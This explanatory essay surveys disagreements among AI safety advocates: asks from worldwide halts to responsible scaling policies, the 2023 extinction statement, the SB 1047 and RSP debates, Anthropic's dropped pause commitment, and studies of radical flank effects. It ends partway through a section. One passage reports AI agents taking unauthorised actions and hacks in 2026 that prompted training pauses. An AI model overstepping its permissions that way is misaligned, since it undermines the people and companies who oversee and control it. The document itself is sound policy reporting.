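# Should AI safety advocates agree on one message?

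## What do AI safety advocates ask for, and what do they agree on?

AI safety advocates warn that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, in the worst case human extinction, and press governments, companies and the public to prevent it. They include academics, campaign groups, research institutes and some of the executives who build the most capable systems. Some want a worldwide halt to development, while others ask for a pause, binding national rules or voluntary company policies. Some advocates think these differences confuse lawmakers and voters, and would like more message discipline, which means that everyone in a movement repeats the same few points and avoids contradicting them in public. Others think that many voices reach more people than one.

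An advocate's message combines a claim about the danger, a request for action (the "ask") and a tone, which can vary independently. Someone may believe that AI will probably kill everyone and still ask only for a reporting law, because nothing stronger seems achievable. Someone else may put the risk at a few per cent and ask for a ban, because they consider even that risk far too high. Radicals ask for heavy restrictions on AI development, while moderates ask for small, incremental changes. These terms describe the ask and not the tone, so someone who calls mildly for a ban is still a radical.

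People inside the field often blur these distinctions. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that "some of the least sensible voices" dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024. He faulted them for using language that recalled religion or science fiction and for demanding extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. The first criticism concerns tone and the second concerns what they asked for, so an advocate could adopt a more sober tone and still demand a halt.

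### From a worldwide halt to company policies

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, asks for the most. It campaigns for a worldwide halt to the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. Its president, Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warned in September 2025 that time was running out to stop a superhuman AI from wiping out humanity (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025). A worldwide halt needs enforcement, and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had already written in *TIME* magazine that the danger might require destroying "a rogue datacenter by airstrike", according to Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023).

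In the same month, March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, made a much smaller request in an open letter. It asked for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed, including Elon Musk, but few people from the leading AI companies did (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). The pause would have ended after six months whether or not anyone had made the systems safer.

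FLI's second statement, of October 2025, was tougher. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work, until there is broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories. Unlike the pause, the prohibition has no end date, but it covers less than MIRI's halt because companies could keep improving their models up to the threshold of superintelligence, which nobody has precisely defined.

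Some proposals would slow development without stopping it. Axios' *First look* (2026) described a July 2026 report that recommends a deal between the major world powers, with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Companies in several countries would still work towards superintelligence, but over perhaps a decade instead of one year.

Binding national rules are a still milder request, and by 2026 there were several proposals for them. A bipartisan House draft in June would have suspended state AI laws for three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, US Senate negotiators wanted to place a duty of care on AI firms, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate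 AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). In October, a bill drafted by Anthropic was leaked. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that safety advocates were "viscerally angry" because they thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic promised to revise it. "Regulate AI" is a poor candidate for a common message because advocates who all favour regulation can still be on opposite sides of a particular bill.

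The mildest of advocates' main requests is that AI companies adopt a responsible scaling policy (RSP), a published commitment to add safeguards or stop scaling when their models reach stated levels of dangerous capability. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Under an RSP, a company names a capability it considers dangerous, such as giving real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, and periodically tests its models for it. The company also states in advance which safeguards a model with that capability requires, such as protection against theft and misuse. If a model shows the capability before the safeguards are ready, the company withholds the model or stops training more powerful ones until they are.

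That last step is a conditional pause, in which development stops when a stated danger sign appears and resumes once stated safeguards are in place. Governments could impose one on a whole industry, but under an RSP the company sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and can rewrite the document. This is why advocates have quarrelled over these policies from the start. Anthropic has since asked for more than voluntary commitments, and in 2026 it called for binding audits of frontier models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

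### The pacing proposals of 2026

In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They wrote that each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The programmer Simon Willison later put the number of signers at 1,324.

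The letter's request is easy to misread. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed that the signers wanted to prepare mechanisms for later use, not change the pace now. News reports were less careful. A CNN story, which ABC11 ran as *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), described the signers as urging the government to slow development so that safety measures could catch up. The signers' own comments vary in the same way, so careless reporting is unlikely to be the only cause. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed to establish common knowledge about "the possible need for coordination mechanisms", while Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race."

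One activist urged Americans to write to Congress in support of the letter and told them not to worry about whether they asked for a halt now or for the capacity to halt later. The activist believed a staffer would record either request as a tally mark for "AI regulation good." If that is right, legislators learn little about the finer differences between asks, at least when no bill is under consideration.

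Amodei went further than the letter in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," adding that progress would still seem fast. He wanted frontier companies to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, with offices, badges and laptops. He also wanted companies to coordinate with help from democratic governments, and those governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, supported pacing but said it did not mean stopping, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta objected to a coordinated slowdown.

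In November, Amodei (2026) turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause. He has moved close to the pause campaigners in how he describes the danger, but he still asks for much less than they do. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, observed that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

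The debate looks confusing to outsiders. In September 2026, National Public Radio published a guide to the factions, *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), which described a range of competing voices and ideologies rather than the two sides readers might have expected. The guide included people outside the safety movement, such as the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, the White House adviser David Sacks and the political strategist Steve Bannon. Some of the confusion therefore comes from people over whom no safety group has any influence. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) had already described a "cacophony" of contradictory views and policy demands.

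### The one-sentence statement of May 2023

The advocates' best-known attempt at a common message did not propose any policy. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a statement one sentence long. It called for the world to treat reducing the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority", alongside other large-scale dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, but no leader of Meta did. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the signatories the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks.

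Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, kept the statement short to unite experts who shared a general worry but disagreed about particular risks or remedies. He told Roose that the center had not wanted to promote "a very large menu" of possible interventions, because a long list "dilutes the message". According to a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the statement was also meant to "open up discussion", since people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. Hendrycks called it a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed such worries only in private.

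The statement worked on those terms, because anyone who raised the subject could now point to a list of names instead of sounding like a crank. ControlAI, a campaign group that briefs British lawmakers on extinction risk, still relies on it. The originator of that campaign wrote in 2026 that the statement was the evidence he shared most, but that it was getting old and the people involved had been less explicit since.

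It is less clear what the signers had agreed to. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, suspected that the lack of detail was a large part of the statement's appeal to company leaders, because it played up the power of their technology without limiting what they could do next. A professor of AI, writing in Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*, thought that such an alarming claim needed an explanation of how extinction could happen. The signers also agreed less on the claim itself than it appeared. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who had signed, explained soon afterwards that he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, not on the word "extinction".

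*What open letters have been written about AI safety?* compares the signatories of FLI's two texts with those of the 2023 statement. With the employee letter added, the record looks like this:

| Text | Ask | Leaders of AI companies who signed |
|---|---|---|
| FLI pause letter, March 2023 | Six-month pause on training the largest models | None except Musk |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | None beyond treating the risk as a priority | Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Amodei |
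| FLI superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibition until safety and public support are established | None, as of October 2025 |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Tools that would make a slowdown possible | Amodei, with chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI |

Company leaders have signed when the text would place little burden on their companies in the near term. Self-interest could explain this, but so could a belief that companies need to pause together. Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a pause by one company would merely change who leads the field (Quartz, 2026). It said a credible slowdown needs several well-resourced laboratories in different countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others have stopped. Someone who believes this has a reason to sign the 2026 letter and refuse the 2023 one, so the signatures alone don't show which motive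 was at work.

### Why the messages differ

In an October 2025 post, Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads FLI, divided the movement into two camps. People in Camp A want to "race to superintelligence safely". They think someone will build it regardless, because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, and would rather their own company or country built it first. People in Camp B say "don't race", because they expect superintelligence to be uncontrollable, or to end in human disempowerment or extinction.

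*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark, rejects the choice between camps. Plan 1 is to get international coordination to stop the race and build superintelligence safely later. Plan 2 is to make the transition go well even if the race continues. People who expect disaster under present conditions will tend to work on Plan 1, while those who think a moderate safety effort may be enough, or is at least more achievable than an international agreement, will tend to work on Plan 2. But someone working on Plan 2 can consistently want Plan 1 to succeed and sign a statement saying so. The reply warns that asking "which side are you on?" could push people who would have supported a halt to side with those who want to race.

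In the discussion that followed, one commenter objected that the plans do compete, because people who are not trying to stop the race have a reason to run it faster.

That fairly describes a company, which cannot both race and stop, but it fits an individual researcher or a small policy group much less well.

Differences of belief partly explain the split. Another commenter on the reply listed points on which people who had followed the whole argument still disagreed: how hard it is to build an AI that accepts correction, how likely a sudden jump in capability is, and whether a long pause would become unstable. Some of the disagreement is about politics, because asking for a pause now looks futile if governments will not act until they have seen a frightening demonstration. ControlAI works from the opposite theory, that most lawmakers have never heard the case. A member of CeSIA, a French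 AI safety centre, has argued that since more people agree on the risks than on the solutions, raising awareness of the risks may do more good than pushing a particular policy.

An advocate's job matters as well. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely. Amodei has stayed at the head of Anthropic, which has hurt his credibility. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Funding also matters. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* estimates, without figures, that far more funding goes to Plan 2. It leaves open whether the large funder Open Philanthropy opposed Plan 1 or just felt uneasy about straying outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people can propose in public without seeming absurd.

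These causes limit what talks between groups can achieve. The CeSIA member complained that the movement was highly uncoordinated, with everyone pushing their own idea. A US advocate who had tried to bring American groups together answered that this had helped somewhat, but that the groups have different funders, principles and interests. The groups told each other what they were working on, but did not drop their own projects to unite behind one.

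## Do modest proposals weaken the case for stopping AI development?

MIRI, which asks for the most, considered softening its message and decided against it. Its 2024 communications strategy argued that only a worldwide halt will stop a misaligned, smarter-than-human AI from destroying humanity. MIRI expects most bills on the subject to end up too weak to matter, because legislators work by compromise. It thinks they will pass and enforce a strong enough law only if they understand that such an AI would kill everyone, including their own children. On this view, advocates who play down the danger to stay credible give up the only way to get that law.

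MIRI also chose to be blunt because hardly anyone else was. Many organisations already bargain and build coalitions, and MIRI thought another would add little. According to MIRI, many of those organisations' staff agree with it in private but "say the watered-down version" in public. MIRI thinks audiences are tired of political manoeuvring and can tell when someone is manipulating them. It accepts that people may discount its views or stop inviting it for a while, and hopes to keep a reputation for plain speaking.

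MIRI has a reason to be blunt because few groups are, but that is no reason for other groups to stop bargaining. Modest proposals are useless only if nothing short of a halt would be enough. Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise RSPs and now works at Anthropic, doesn't accept that. He wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he doesn't think the only alternatives are dramatically better safeguards and almost certain disaster, and that he wants to reduce risk at the margin. If he is right, a safeguard that removes a tenth of the risk is worth having even if a halt never comes, though it barely matters if MIRI is right.

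MIRI also makes a smaller request while it works towards a shutdown. It asks governments and AI companies to build an "off-switch", meaning the international controls on computing power and the procedures they would need to halt dangerous development later. Company employees requested something similar two years later in *Pacing the Frontier*. MIRI objects to people making small requests while hiding how bad they think things are, but it can't object to small requests as such, since it makes one itself.

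### The dispute over SB 1047

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (June 2025), MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argued that a modest proposal makes a dire warning look insincere. It would "practically be fishy," he wrote, for people who really believed that AI would kill everyone to propose a bill that requires annual reports. He thinks listeners notice the mismatch and look for some other motive.

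Soares's example was SB 1047, a California bill that, as he describes it, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Some of his friends helped draft it, and he advised making it much more explicit about extinction and the need for regulation with teeth. The first drafts had "the faintest of teeth", which the legislature soon removed. The bill passed, but the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters thought this proved Soares wrong, because the bill had been slightly too controversial and a weaker one might have become law. Soares drew the opposite lesson, citing Senator Ted Cruz, who had said that regulation would make the US fall behind China, and J.D. Vance, who had said it would entrench the existing companies. Soares took this to show that politicians saw an ordinary industry seeking favourable rules and had not heard a warning about extinction.

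Both theories predict the veto. If bills fail when they alarm industry, SB 1047 was likely to fail because it was still too strong. If bills fail when politicians don't grasp the stakes, it was likely to fail because its backers hadn't spelled them out. To tell the theories apart, someone would have to put a bolder or weaker bill to the same governor, or find good evidence about his reasons. Soares concedes that the evidence "didn't actually discriminate between our views". The remarks by Cruz and Vance don't settle the question either. Neither man had a say over a California bill, and an opponent of regulation can call regulation a gift to China whether or not he has understood the argument about extinction.

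Soares and his friends split in the same way over an interview in which Vance was unsure whether the US could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, since China might not pause. Some of the friends thought Vance was intent on racing, while Soares thought he had begun to engage with the real problem. Soares thinks the warm advance praise for his book has since supported his side. The drafter conceded that the praise had slightly changed their view of the Overton window, but added that courage working in 2025 doesn't mean it would have worked in 2023.

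Soares's request to other advocates is milder than his talk of cowardice suggests. He defines courage as naming the problem you actually see. Advocates can do this politely, even while telling a senator that he needn't agree and offering to work together where their interests overlap. Soares would consider it courageous for someone at an AI company to say, "All the AI companies should shut down, but I'm building the technology anyway because I expect to do it better than the next person." He objects when someone who fears superintelligence talks only about terrorists and bioweapons. One commenter, who rejects the claim that everyone will die, agreed that people should state their beliefs without embarrassment. Another warned against treating contentious claims as obvious, because listeners then feel less free to object.

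### The RSP debate of October 2023

RSPs are a better test than SB 1047, because in October 2023 people on both sides wrote down what they expected, and three years have passed since then.

Evan Hubinger defended responsible scaling policies (RSPs) in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He was a research scientist at Anthropic who had helped draft its RSP, and had previously been a research fellow at MIRI for three years. He welcomed the public support pause campaigners were building, but thought their demand was too vague for any government or company to act on. Anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop presumably has some idea of when it should end, and he suggested writing that condition into an RSP. He also thought companies would find it easier to promise to stop at some future level of capability than to stop immediately.

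Hubinger then described how this could lead to safety. Companies would adopt the policies voluntarily, and governments would base binding regulation on them. Eventually the rules would block any model capable of taking over until its developer understood it well enough to rule out hidden bad aims. He even thought this was the best way to stop AI development entirely, by setting thresholds that nobody could meet.

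Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, was a more reluctant supporter in *We're Not Ready* (2023). He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause now. He put the risk of misaligned AI running the world at between 10 and 90 per cent if developers built AI that powerful relatively soon, on something like the current path.

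But he feared that campaigning for a pause would produce only a partial one. For example, a temporary ban on large training runs might leave companies free to improve their algorithms and accumulate chips, which could lead to very fast progress when the ban ended. He saw RSPs as a good compromise, because people who thought the risk was remote, or less urgent than staying ahead of other countries, could still agree that certain conditions would justify stopping. He added that company policies would not be enough, and that regulation should almost certainly be stricter.

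Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, of the London AI company Conjecture, attacked this kind of compromise in a post called "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy". They had met many people who privately thought that in a saner world all progress towards human-level AI would stop, but publicly backed only what seemed feasible. Their newest example was responsible scaling policies, which many safety people endorsed much more loudly than they voiced that belief. Leahy and Alfour called this lying, whatever the intention. They also said it made their own work harder, because people kept telling them that they were a minority and that most of the safety community accepted further scaling.

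The most popular reply was that supporting a second-best policy isn't dishonest. Someone can want a minimum wage of $20 an hour and campaign for $15 because it is more achievable, so long as they don't misstate their preference elsewhere. Another reader asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy and in company safety teams held the belief that Leahy and Alfour attributed to them. If they didn't, Leahy and Alfour would be treating sincere disagreement as deceit. Karnofsky, at least, had written that he wanted a pause, alongside his reasons for asking for less.

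A commenter on Hubinger's post worried more narrowly that policymakers would get too favorable a picture of RSPs. Anthropic's policy left the safeguards for the most dangerous models to be decided later, and it allowed the company to break its commitments if it feared losing to a less careful rival. The commenter also argued that advocates partly determine what is feasible, because a moratorium becomes less realistic the more often respected groups call it unrealistic. Someone else predicted that when a pause really mattered, the companies would interpret their policies in a way that let them continue. Hubinger agreed that this was a serious concern and said he was writing partly to increase public scrutiny.

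### What became of the promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic wrote in its first policy that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. PC Gamer quotes this passage in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Anthropic kept the promise in its policy for more than two years while loosening the details. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records the changes. In October 2024 the company stopped specifying its tests in advance and lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time its models reached the current one. In May it excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the threats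 its security had to withstand. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which made that last change, still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed the commitment. It blamed stronger competition and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. The policy now recommends safeguards for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It still promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, or if every competitor at that level has contained the risk and Anthropic has not. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances.

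Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, led the rewrite. He expected a long "grey zone" in which a company can neither make a good case that its models are safe nor persuade the world that they are dangerous. He thought a lone pause then would mostly look like a false alarm. He also wrote that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal of RSPs. METR, the nonprofit evaluator that had developed the idea with him, had said from the start that a company might continue development in some scenarios if its rivals did.

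He accepted, though, that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was binding itself "to the mast". A commenter on his post reported hearing Anthropic employees say so more than a dozen times. Mowshowitz wrote that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments.

The critics of 2023 were right about how Anthropic would behave, since it withdrew the promise before keeping it required a great sacrifice. They were also largely right about the rosy picture, although the best evidence concerns people close to the field, not policymakers. In early 2025 a reviewer of Hubinger's post found it mostly reasonable in retrospect, but thought that voluntary RSPs were not pauses done right, while RSPs imposed through international regulation might be. Hubinger replied that government had always been the second step of his plan. That is true, but in November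 2026 Amodei was still asking for such a law.

The timing of Anthropic's policy rewrite has also been awkward. The old policy required very strong security once a model reached a threshold for dramatically speeding up AI research. Karnofsky had judged that the company could not achieve such security in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting its models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Less than nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the current version of the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models", not on current ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by July. Under the new policy,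 crossing it does not by itself require a pause.

Yet in the summer of 2026 Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after its systems had taken unauthorised actions, and OpenAI did the same for two weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who welcomed the pauses but wanted predictable and verifiable ones, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". On 30 November Amodei delayed the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, a decision he called proactive (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Anthropic's pauses count against the view that a company in a race will never stop alone. But they are far shorter than the one Karnofsky thought the old rules might demand, and Anthropic chose their length.

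None of this shows that RSPs made a halt less likely, which was the more serious charge. Nobody can observe how governments would have behaved without the policies. The policies also did some good. Karnofsky believes that without something like the RSP, Anthropic's models would be easier to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, because the policy got many departments to work on the same problem.

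The conditional pause also remains a legislative proposal. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Amodei would rather block new models until safeguards are ready than limit the computing power available for research. In the same essay, however, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The commenter under Hubinger's post had complained about such remarks three years earlier.

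### Does moderate work keep people honest?

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the nonprofit Redwood Research, defended moderate work on different grounds in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025), arguing that it is good for the advocate's own thinking. He spends much of his time trying to persuade AI company staff to adopt relatively cheap safeguards. They know the technology and their employers well, so they notice when he bluffs and attack the weak parts of his arguments. He makes specific requests and can see whether anyone acts on them. He can also add caveats without losing his audience. Radicals mostly address politicians and the public, who know less and whose attention they have to win, so in his view they face less pressure to get the details right.

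Shlegeris didn't claim that this makes the moderates' strategy correct. He accepted that moderates can grow too friendly with AI companies, and thought that working at one could substantially distort a person's judgement. He attributed some of his difference with the radicals to specialisation, and said he could imagine doing their kind of work himself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, replied that moderates had made some very bad forecasts. He cited work linked to Open Philanthropy that put the median date for human-level AI at 2050, and a report by Joe Carlsmith that estimated the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent. He suspected that people in those circles arrived at such numbers because they sounded reasonable to their peers. He also said that Carlsmith had given only an 80 per cent chance that anyone would even try to build AI that acts on its own. Much as Shlegeris would have predicted,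 an informed audience caught this error by a leading radical. Other commenters pointed out that the figure concerned strong incentives to build a more narrowly defined kind of system, and Yudkowsky accepted the correction.

Another commenter observed that Yudkowsky was criticising moderate beliefs, while Shlegeris was defending moderate strategies. The commenter held many political opinions from outside the Overton window but voted for whichever mainstream party seemed less bad at the time. Similarly, Shlegeris asks companies for changes they could make easily, yet he described those companies as "thoughtlessly lumbering towards the destruction of the world". His critics can reasonably ask whether years of making such requests will weaken that belief, but the requests don't show that it has weakened.

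The history of RSPs still exposes a weakness in his argument. Company staff are good judges of whether a safeguard will work, but they are worse placed to judge whether their employer will keep an expensive promise, because they have reasons to want to believe it will. The employees who told outsiders that the RSP was a binding commitment for Anthropic may well have been sincere. An advocate who gets feedback mainly from people like them could be rigorous about the technology and still trust the company too much.

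### Candour about the danger and the choice of ask

Leahy and Alfour are right that an advocate who wants a halt shouldn't lead an official to think they would be content with less. That doesn't mean the advocate must ask the official for a halt. The adviser in the minimum-wage example can press for $15 and, if asked, admit to wanting $20. Supporters of an RSP can likewise call it an improvement, as long as they also say that the company can rewrite it and that they think regulation is necessary.

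This kind of candour can make a bill harder to pass. The SB 1047 drafter thought that even a weak bill had been too controversial, and opponents would have found it easier to attack if its drafters had announced that they wanted to stop AI development. An advocate may decide not to bring up a halt at every meeting. That is different from denying that they want one, or from telling officials that a halt is unrealistic while privately hoping for it, which makes it harder for others to ask for one.

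The commenter under Hubinger's post had said it would have been easier to support an approach whose proponents said that a moratorium or licensing regime would be great, and that RSPs might be useful in the meantime. Hubinger answered that he definitely agreed.

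## Do radical voices help or hurt moderate ones?

A group that demands a halt to AI development affects how people see groups that ask for less, even if the groups never speak to each other. Sociologists call the resulting change in support for the moderates a radical flank effect. It is positive if support rises and negative if it falls.

Radical voices could help moderate ones by making their demands look modest. Someone who has just heard a demand to shut down frontier AI worldwide may find mandatory safety tests a reasonable compromise. Russell Train, who headed the US Environmental Protection Agency in the 1970s, joked that he was grateful for the combative campaigner David Brower because other environmentalists seemed reasonable beside him (*How Bill McKibben's radical idea of fossil-fuel divestment transformed the climate debate*, The Conversation, 2017).

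Radicals could hurt moderates by association if listeners see the separate groups as one movement and hold the radicals' claims or conduct against everyone in it. For example, a senator who thinks a halt to AI development is absurd might stop meeting with anyone who worries about AI.

### What pause campaigners expect

Holly Elmore, who founded the US branch of the campaign group PauseAI, wants an indefinite worldwide moratorium on frontier models. In 2023 she argued that AI safety had relied on the "inside game" of work within companies and governments, and had neglected the "outside game" of protest and public pressure. Her model was animal welfare, where she had worked before. The Humane League campaigns and protests to get food companies to treat animals better. A company that ignores it may face a harsher group such as Direct Action Everywhere, whose members might break into its farms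 at night and film them, which makes the Humane League's milder demands more attractive. Elmore expected outside pressure to help AI evaluators in the same way, since they depended on companies' goodwill for access to models.

This kind of leverage works on companies directly, even if nobody thinks better of the moderates. Elmore also expected the contrast with radicals to help moderates by moving the Overton window. She thought moderates could hurt radicals, though. Most people don't find it intuitive that someone would help build a dangerous technology to protect them from it, so they may conclude that the danger is small or the warning insincere.

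A PauseAI volunteer who had left a career in machine learning made a related argument in reply to Shlegeris's defence of moderate work. The volunteer described a "pincer movement", in which radicals prime an audience that moderates can then persuade more easily. The volunteer asked for a pause because that was their real position, but this argument made them worry less about doing harm if they had picked the wrong side. One drawback they named was that, as an activist, they struggled to get a proper two-way conversation with staff at frontier companies.

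Elmore worried most about party politics. If Donald Trump adopted "Pause AI" as a slogan, she wrote, his opponents might start to identify with the people who want to develop AI faster. She hoped a diverse coalition would make the movement harder to pigeonhole.

Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, worried more about how pause advocacy would change the movement's own culture. He described two futures, admitting that he exaggerated both. AI safety might become the place where the best young researchers go to talk about AI models, with plenty of competent people ready to help when the public demands regulation. Or it might come to resemble environmentalism, reaching more people but often driving away experts. Someone had already called a friend of his, a machine learning researcher, "worse than Hitler". Ngo feared that such a movement would obstruct useful safety research, much as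 some environmentalists obstruct nuclear power.

One reply drew the opposite lesson from the comparison, arguing that a movement of researchers might make steady progress and still be too slow, while one like environmentalism might win national laws, international cooperation and huge research budgets. Ngo agreed that climate activists had done well at getting money into renewable energy, but he thought a lack of money was less of an obstacle in AI safety research. He accepted that his argument was an "intuition pump", and he wasn't asking anyone to stop advocating a pause.

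Another objection is to how certain MIRI sounds, rather than to what it asks for. A commenter on MIRI's communications strategy thought that near-certain doom "sounds crazy" to most people, and that MIRI is prominent enough for its confidence to discredit everyone else. The commenter preferred to say that experts are so divided that nobody can call the technology safe. Someone who was careful not to speak for MIRI replied that its leaders are sure, so professing doubt would be dishonest. But MIRI could give its own estimate and add that many experts give lower ones. That would be just as honest and would help listeners distinguish MIRI's view from other people's.

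### Radical tactics and radical demands

In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran two online experiments to test whether a radical group makes a moderate one look better by contrast or worse by association. Participants first read about one group in a movement, whose demands and tactics the researchers varied separately. They then all read the same description of a moderate group in that movement.

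The first experiment, on animal rights, had 1,116 participants. Average support for the moderate group was 5.25 on a seven-point scale when the other group blocked traffic and threw animal blood over meat lorries, and 5.01 when the other group held marches and teach-ins. The second experiment, on climate change, had 1,656 participants. Support for the moderate group was 73.2 out of 100 when the other group damaged property and threw stones at cars, and 69.3 when the other group was peaceful. Both differences are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. Participants also rated the moderate group as less radical after reading about radical tactics, as a contrast effect would predict.

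A radical demand had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. In the climate experiment the other group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within a year. Average support for the moderate group came out as follows:

| Other group's demand | Peaceful tactics | Property damage and stone-throwing |
|---|---|---|
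| Phase-out over 15 years | 68.4 | 73.5 |
| End of all fossil fuels within a year | 70.2 | 72.8 |

This matters for AI safety because its advocates differ mostly in what they ask for. MIRI and PauseAI write, lobby and hold rallies, so the 70.2 is closest to their case. That is less than two points above the 68.4 for a peaceful group with a mild demand, a gap that chance could easily produce with roughly 400 people in each condition.

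The violent tactics raised participants' ratings of how radical the tactics were by 46 points, while the extreme demand raised ratings of how radical the agenda was by only 26, so a more shocking demand might have had a clearer effect. But participants certainly noticed the demands. In the animal rights experiment, support for the other group averaged 4.46 when it wanted better farms and 2.53 when it wanted to end all use of animals. The extreme demand reduced support for the group that made it, but not for the moderate group. That is mildly reassuring for moderates who fear that MIRI will reduce their support, and disappointing for radicals who hope to make moderates look more reasonable by contrast.

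Simpson and colleagues warned that their design may favour contrast, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession. Participants also answered comprehension questions about each group, which gave them good reason to distinguish the two. Someone half-listening to a news report would have neither of these aids to telling the groups apart.

A larger experiment in France, reported in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, found no contrast effect. Researchers showed a representative sample of 8,001 people protests ranging from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure. The extreme protests did not help a more moderate climate group. They reduced willingness to join the movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and both fell further as the protests became more extreme.

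Other experiments suggest that the damage doesn't extend beyond the protesters. Joly found that people disliked obstructive climate protests, but their support for the activists' goals didn't change significantly. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reported a similar pattern in studies of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. These samples are much smaller than the French one, so the studies could have missed a modest effect.

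### Evidence from real campaigns

In November 2022, activists from the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto its overhead gantries. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, had the polling company YouGov survey the same 1,415 people before and after the protests. According to Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*, support for Friends of the Earth, a more conventional environmental organisation, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. Ostarek and colleagues published the results in a journal in 2024.

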